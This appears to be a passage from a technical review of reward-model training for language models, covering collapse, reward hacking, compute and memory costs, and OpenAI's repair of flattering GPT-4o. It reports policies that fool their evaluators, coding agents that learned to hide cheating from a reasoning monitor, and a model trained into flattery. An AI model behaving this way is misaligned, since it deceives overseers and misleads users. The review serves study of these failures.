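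The oracle is also an odd stand-in for human judgment, because it scores an answer by how predictable the text is under the frozen starting model. Relaxed FPO may therefore have won partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, as a stronger KL penalty would. A comparison with the untrained model would help test this, but the results don't include one.

Caution may also explain some of the lead, since the judge was told to penalize confident false statements. In the published examples, the relaxed version sometimes declined to answer. It did so when asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, while the standard model correctly answered that none do. General ability didn't suffer, as all three models scored about 49 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

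The theory is also limited by its assumption that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 checkpoints of their small neural reward model and found that the loss curved downward in at least one direction at every checkpoint. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed with the inverse matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the directions are identical.

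The language-model experiment avoided this difficulty because it trained only the reward model's last layer, and the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in that layer's weights. The experiment therefore can't show how FPO behaves when the whole reward model is trained.

### How general collapse is

The FPO paper's abstract presents collapse as a problem with standard iterative training, but the paper's simulations suggest a narrower conclusion. A reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units led the policy far from the ideal answer. With 256 units per layer, collapse largely disappeared, even though the policy was still trained without the steering term.

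The amount of past data used to train the reward model also mattered. The simulation produced five new labeled answers per round for 4,000 rounds, and the small reward model normally trained on the latest 50. Training it on the latest 500 didn't reliably help, but keeping the full history, which reached 20,000 answers by the end, let ordinary training approach the ideal. Either keeping the full history or using a larger reward model was enough to prevent most of the damage.

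Wolf and colleagues asked whether repeated refitting solves overoptimization, postpones it, or reproduces it in new forms. Their simulation with fresh labels suggests that refitting partly solves the problem, since the gap between the reward model's average score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. But policies trained further from an overoptimized version didn't recover, so policies can still collapse even with true labels.

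Meta's chat characters, described earlier, went through 15 generations with one clear failure, after which they improved again. So collapse looks like a risk under particular conditions rather than the normal outcome of retraining a reward model. We can't tell from the simulations how common those conditions are. A large reward model is less likely to lack capacity, but it may still learn the wrong function.

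### Shared shortcuts

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a broader version of the problem and attributes reward hacking to three forces. The reward compresses many human values into one score, optimization exploits what the score leaves out, and the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other. Without outside information, this mutual adaptation can lead both models to treat some easy feature as a sign of quality. The two then agree more and more, which looks like progress to a developer who watches only the reward.

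The survey supports the need for outside data with an experiment in which Lu, Wang and colleagues (*URPO*, 2025) trained a single 7-billion-parameter network both to write answers and to rank its own answers. The training mixture combined preference data, checkable problems and open-ended instructions. Versions trained with preference data scored about 85 percent on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, while a version trained without it scored 62.4 percent.

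That is good evidence that a network needs preference data to become a reliable judge, but it isn't an example of collapse. The network scored 57.2 percent before training, so its judgment improved slightly even without preference data. The result also doesn't show whether the quality of its answers fell.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) offers closer evidence from a policy and reward model that shared one adapter, a small set of added weights. The policy solved a growing share of its training problems, but its score fell on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. The average length of the texts it trained on dropped from 185 to 95 tokens within five rounds. In a comparison run, training performance rose slightly more, while the HumanEval score stayed near its starting level and the average length stayed near 180 tokens. The policy with the shared adapter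 drifted from the starting model under all three forms of regularization tested. The results may not apply to two separate networks, whose updates can't directly overwrite each other.

### Anchors outside the loop

An outside anchor is any source of information about quality that the two models can't change. Fresh human labels are the most direct kind, and Wolf and colleagues' simulation is the best evidence for them, although it used a gold model in place of human labelers. The padding example suggests spending part of the labeling budget on answers the current policy would rarely write, such as those from human writers or other models, because labels on the policy's own answers may not show that a very different kind of answer would be better.

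Providing correct answers for a small share of prompts can sometimes stop a policy from exploiting its evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy's reward came from an evaluator model's answers to questions about the policy's solutions. Accuracy rose, then fell sharply while the reward kept climbing, because the policy had learned to get a "yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 10 percent, or even 1 percent, of the prompts prevented the fall.

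The 1 percent result is surprising, since a trick that works on the other 99 percent of prompts should still raise the average reward. Perhaps the anchored prompts discourage the trick before it becomes common. Stopping training early based on validation accuracy also avoided the fall, but left the evaluator as easy to fool as before. These tasks had correct answers. For open-ended preferences, people would have to supply the anchor, and no comparable experiment shows how few labels would be enough.

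Fixed written standards can also help keep joint training from reinforcing its own errors. In the EvoRubrics experiments, removing the reference rubrics left the policy below its starting level on two of three tests.

Replaying old data keeps the reward model from forgetting what it learned earlier. But if the training loop produced the old labels itself, replaying them adds no outside information and repeats the earlier mistakes.

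Another proposal, which Wang, Tian and colleagues discuss, is to train the reward model adversarially, so that it learns not to reward the policy's latest exploits without needing new human labels in every round. This can repair known weaknesses, but it still requires an outside standard for deciding which high-scoring answers are exploits.

Held-out judges can reveal that something has gone wrong, as HumanEval did in the coding study, but they don't correct the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) that reward models trained on the same data share biases, so held-out judges work best when they are trained on different data from the reward model.

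A judge also becomes much less useful once its verdicts enter the reward. The survey cites work on coding agents in which a monitor that read the agents' reasoning was good at catching reward hacking. When training began to use the monitor's verdicts, the agents learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning. Even using a held-out judge to pick the best of many checkpoints favors those that happen to fool it, so the final evaluation needs a judge that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

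## What each choice costs and what developers do

Fresh labels, repeated refits and held-out judges make training safer but cost money. The table compares what the four choices usually require.

| | Reward model only | Policy only | Reward model, then policy | Both, repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | One set, before use | One set, before policy training | One set, before reward-model training | One set at the start and, in many versions, more each round |
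| Models in memory during training | Reward model | Policy, usually with a reference model | Policy, reference model and reward model; PPO adds a critic | The same, plus the reward model's gradients and optimizer data if both models train in one loop |
| Answers generated during training | None, apart from those people label | None in ordinary DPO; new ones throughout in online DPO | New ones at every step | New ones at every step, some of which may need labels |
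| Extra computing per user query | N − 1 more answers and N scores for best-of-N | None | None | None |
| Work when preferences change | Collect labels and refit the reward model | Collect labels and retrain the policy | Collect labels, refit the reward model and retrain the policy | Add labels to the next round and update both models |

### Memory

A model in training takes far more memory than a frozen one. With common settings, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer's high-precision copy and running averages. A frozen parameter takes only 2. The table applies these figures to models of 8 billion parameters each. It excludes the memory for intermediate results and text generation, which can be large.

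| Training | Models being trained | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | Reward model | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 160 GB |
| GRPO, reward model updated in the same loop | Policy, reward model | Reference | 272 GB |
| PPO, fixed reward model | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 288 GB |

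An H100, the Nvidia processor (GPU) used in many of the experiments below, has 80 GB of memory, so even the smallest of these jobs needs two of them. DPO's memory use drops to 128 GB if the developer computes the reference model's probabilities in advance. A smaller reward model lowers the other totals but may be easier to exploit.

Developers can reduce the hardware they need in several ways. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia toolkit that keeps the reference model's weights in ordinary computer memory and swaps them with the policy's when needed. It does the same with the reward model and the critic, so PPO's four models need two groups of GPUs instead of four.

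Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves more by freezing the original model and training a small set of added weights. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Shen and colleagues found that LoRA cut the minimum number of 80 GB GPUs from 32 to 8 and processed five times as many examples per GPU. The LoRA model scored 7.43 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, against 7.54 with full training, a difference they consider noise. They tested a supervised method called SteerLM, but the saving should carry over to preference training because it comes from not storing most of the gradients and optimizer data.

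### Training time

Ordinary DPO takes a few times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts training at about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and says DPO may also need a forward pass through the reference model, which takes about 2. With that pass, DPO needs 2 × (6 + 2) = 16 operations because it processes two answers per prompt, while supervised fine-tuning on one answer needs 6, so DPO should take about 2.7 times as long. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) gives a similar ratio, estimating 32.6 hours for DPO and 11.0 for supervised fine-tuning, both with LoRA on one H100. The GRPO runs in the same study used four H100s.

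A single DPO run can be cheap. In *GAW-PO* (2026), full preference training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs took roughly 40 GPU-hours, which would cost about $80 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Finding good settings takes much more compute. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 1,787 H100-hours for all its DPO training runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one dataset, and another 723 for evaluation. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, evaluation took more H100-hours than training (410 compared with 234). Most developers would search less thoroughly, but they would still need to budget for more than the final run.

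In reinforcement learning, most of the time goes into writing answers, because the policy generates them one token at a time. Shen and colleagues timed PPO with Llama 3 models, using a policy and a critic of equal size:

| | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| H100 GPUs | 96 | 1,008 |
| Answers per step | 128 | 128 |
| Time per step | 53.7 seconds | 164.6 seconds |
| Time spent generating answers | 35.8 seconds | 140.1 seconds |
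| Time spent updating weights | 8.5 seconds | 5.6 seconds |

One step with the larger model used about 46 GPU-hours, slightly more than the whole DPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures date from 2024 and depend heavily on software. When Shen and colleagues removed the specialized generation software, a step with the smaller model took 372 seconds, nearly seven times as long.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives compute figures for DPO and reinforcement learning on one 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. A full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per job, so each job used at most 1,152 GPU-hours. The first reinforcement-learning runs took about five days, including at least a day lost to instability. The team later continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly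 a hundred times the limit for one DPO job. These figures don't show how much compute each method needs to reach the same quality, since the model wrote long reasoning texts and the team kept training it because it was still improving.

### The cost of updating both models

Alternating between training the reward model and the policy need not take much longer than training the policy alone. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, refitting the reward model twice on old labels added about 21 percent to the time needed for three rounds of policy training. Collecting new labels could easily cost more than the computing.

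Huang and colleagues, who developed R2M, call retraining the reward model at every iteration computationally prohibitive. Memory is probably the main obstacle, since the requirement calculated earlier rises from 160 to 272 GB when the reward model also trains. When they measured the resources used by a full reward-model update, they had to switch off the policy's gradients to avoid running out of memory. The extra arithmetic is less of a problem because generation usually takes most of the time. Scoring an answer takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes another 6. R2M avoids most of the added memory by updating only a small part of the reward model.

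Using several reward models takes more compute than using one, even if they are never updated after training. Ono and colleagues point out that an ensemble requires training every member and running all of them during policy training. They also note that public reward models often come without their training data. A developer can still refit such a model on new labels, but can't reweight or replay the original pairs.

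### When best-of-N becomes more expensive

Best-of-N needs no policy training, but its extra cost recurs with every query. The following example is illustrative. Suppose that training the policy costs as much as generating 2 million answers, and that the trained policy's single answer is as good as the frozen policy's best of N. Both options use the same reward model, so its cost cancels out. Ignoring the cost of scoring, the two options cost the same after:

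2,000,000 / (N − 1) queries

| N | Extra answers per query | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | About 667,000 queries |
| 16 | 15 | About 133,000 queries |
| 64 | 63 | About 32,000 queries |

At 10,000 queries a day, best-of-16 becomes the more expensive option after about two weeks. If scoring an answer costs a tenth as much as writing it, the break-even point falls to about 120,000 queries. The count restarts whenever the developer retrains the policy, so a developer who retrains monthly should compare the break-even point with a month's queries.

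Shen and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of the training run that would take as much GPU time as generating the 2 million answers. One training step with the 70-billion-parameter model used 96 GPUs for 53.7 seconds, while generating the answers used the policy's 64 GPUs for 35.8 seconds. The whole step therefore took about 2.25 times as much GPU time as generation alone, so the equivalent run would sample about 890,000 answers. The small run described earlier, with 25,600 sampled answers, would take as much GPU time as generating 57,600. Best-of-16 would then need more total GPU time than training the policy after only 3,840 queries.

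Given its computing cost, best-of-N therefore makes sense mainly for trials, services with few users, and tasks where a better answer is worth many times what it costs to generate.

Developers can also do the selection only once, during training. Nie and colleagues at Meta do this by fine-tuning the policy on its highest-scoring replies. The policy then generates a single reply for each user prompt, which takes the normal amount of compute.

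### Labels and changing preferences

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, warns that figures for training compute leave out the cost of collecting human labels. That cost can be much larger. If people had labeled the 209,000 pairs in the 7-billion-parameter example at a hypothetical ten cents each, the labels would have cost $20,900, compared with $80 for the training run. Skilled annotators would cost more.

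When preferences change and the developer uses best-of-N, a new reward model takes effect with the next query. With the other choices, users see no change until the developer has retrained, tested and released a new policy.

A narrow change can require little retraining. Nie and colleagues use DPO with a small set of preference pairs to patch urgent safety and style problems. They acknowledge that DPO learns from answers the current policy didn't generate, but find that it works for these fixes without complicating the rest of training. They use reinforcement learning for the main goal, user engagement.

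### How developers combine the methods

Recent published recipes seldom rely on one method. They often divide the work according to how far the developer trusts the available reward.

Where a program can check the answers, developers may skip the learned reward model. DeepSeek did this when training R1-Zero, an earlier version of its reasoning model R1, and based the rewards on fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. In its 2025 report on R1, the company said that a neural reward model might be open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining it would take more computing and complicate the process. Zeng and colleagues describe a later reproduction with a similar rule-based reward, which gives 1 point for the right format and 2 for the right answer, and subtracts points for mistakes in either.

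R1-Zero, which was trained with rule-based rewards, sometimes mixed languages within an answer, so DeepSeek added supervised and preference-based training for R1. The final stage of reinforcement learning used learned reward models for general requests. According to the *Nature* version of the report, DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. Limiting the policy's exposure to a learned reward model in this way is an alternative to refitting the reward model.

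Amazon's researchers apply the same reasoning to training order. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight training stages for a model with 106 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, followed by reasoning and coding, where programs check the results, then instruction following and three stages of tool use. RLHF comes last because its reward scores open-ended quality and is the easiest to exploit. The recipe has no DPO stage and uses no new human labels.

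A language model grades the instruction-following stage, which comes before two stages with rewards based on rules or tests, so the order isn't simply from programs to judges. Chang and colleagues explain that the policy could already follow instructions fairly well, which left little room to exploit the judge, and they saw no serious reward hacking at that stage.

The final RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1 to 89.1 percent on difficult prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on creative writing. The creative-writing score was still below the 60.3 percent of the official model built on the same base. Two of three search benchmarks hardly changed during this stage, and the third fell from 54.0 to 51.4 percent. Running RLHF last limits the time for reward hacking, but it doesn't protect skills learned earlier, since every stage updates the same weights. Chang and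 colleagues say some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than controlled comparisons.

The Allen Institute for AI trained its 2024 Tülu 3 models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues kept this order for Olmo 3 and report gains at each stage for the version that reasons before answering. They found that the policy learned reasoning skills from DPO that it did not learn from supervised fine-tuning alone, and that DPO prepared it for reinforcement learning. For the version that answers immediately, they also chose DPO pairs that encourage short replies. Reinforcement learning then improved that version's skills while keeping its replies short.

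### Who refreshes the reward model

Nie and colleagues give the clearest recent account of a developer that updates its reward models. Meta trained new ones for each generation of its chat characters. One reward model scores single replies and guides the policy's training. Another compares two replies directly. The team evaluates policies with both, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first may still do badly on the second.

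The team began with online DPO and switched to a version of GRPO after live tests showed higher engagement. But they write that several other design choices can matter more than the loss, including the source of the prompts, which they take from conversations with recent versions of the model.

Rufus-Air's training stages run once, in sequence, and end with RLHF, so there is no later round of preference training that would need an updated reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes repeated updates to preference data and reward models as normal in production systems, but does not name any developer that makes them.

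Companies publish too little about the leading commercial models for outsiders to tell whether they mostly use fixed reward models, refit them between rounds or update them together with the policy. Chang and colleagues complain that descriptions of this part of training often resemble system cards, the documents in which companies summarize a model's behavior and safety tests, and omit the details another team would need. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that its reinforcement learning combines reward signals from several sources, but it doesn't give their weights or say how often it refits any learned reward models.

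### Repairing GPT-4o

The same account is a rare public description of a repair. The April 2025 update that made the model flattering added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

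A reward can go wrong in this way even if no single scorer gets worse. In an invented example, the main signal prefers an honest answer and the thumbs signal prefers a flattering one:

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 60% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Flattering answer | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

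The flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than about 43 percent of the weight. This can happen even if the thumbs signal predicts users' clicks perfectly and the main signal is as accurate as before, in which case testing each signal on its own task would find nothing wrong.

Meta's team was more cautious with similar data. They trained models to predict several user reactions, but found the data noisy even after filtering. They used only two of these predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. These served only to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

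OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. Late on April 27, it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The company traced the problem largely to the reward but repaired the product by replacing the policy. Correcting the reward would not have changed the released model, because training had already built the flattery into its weights. The rollback left the reward uncorrected, so another policy trained on the same combination of signals could have developed the same fault.

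A developer can test whether the reward model or the policy is causing flattery by collecting flattering answers from the policy, writing honest alternatives and scoring both with the full combination of rewards used in training. If the flattering answers score higher, the reward needs correcting before any retraining. If the honest answers score higher and the policy still flatters, the cause is more likely to be the policy's training, for example behavior learned in supervised fine-tuning that reinforcement learning didn't remove.

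Comparing saved checkpoints can narrow the search further. Nie and colleagues track features such as length, formatting and emoji use after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to see which stage changed them. They also check whether the preferred answers in their data have more of a feature than the rejected ones. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery at the time, and its account doesn't report retraining the model with each change removed in turn. Its explanation is plausible, but it can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed compared with memory or the newer data.

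The other choices would have required different repairs. With a frozen policy and best-of-N, removing the thumbs signal would have changed the answers at once. A policy trained with DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the developer would have had to look for the fault in the preference pairs and then retrain the policy or return to an earlier version.
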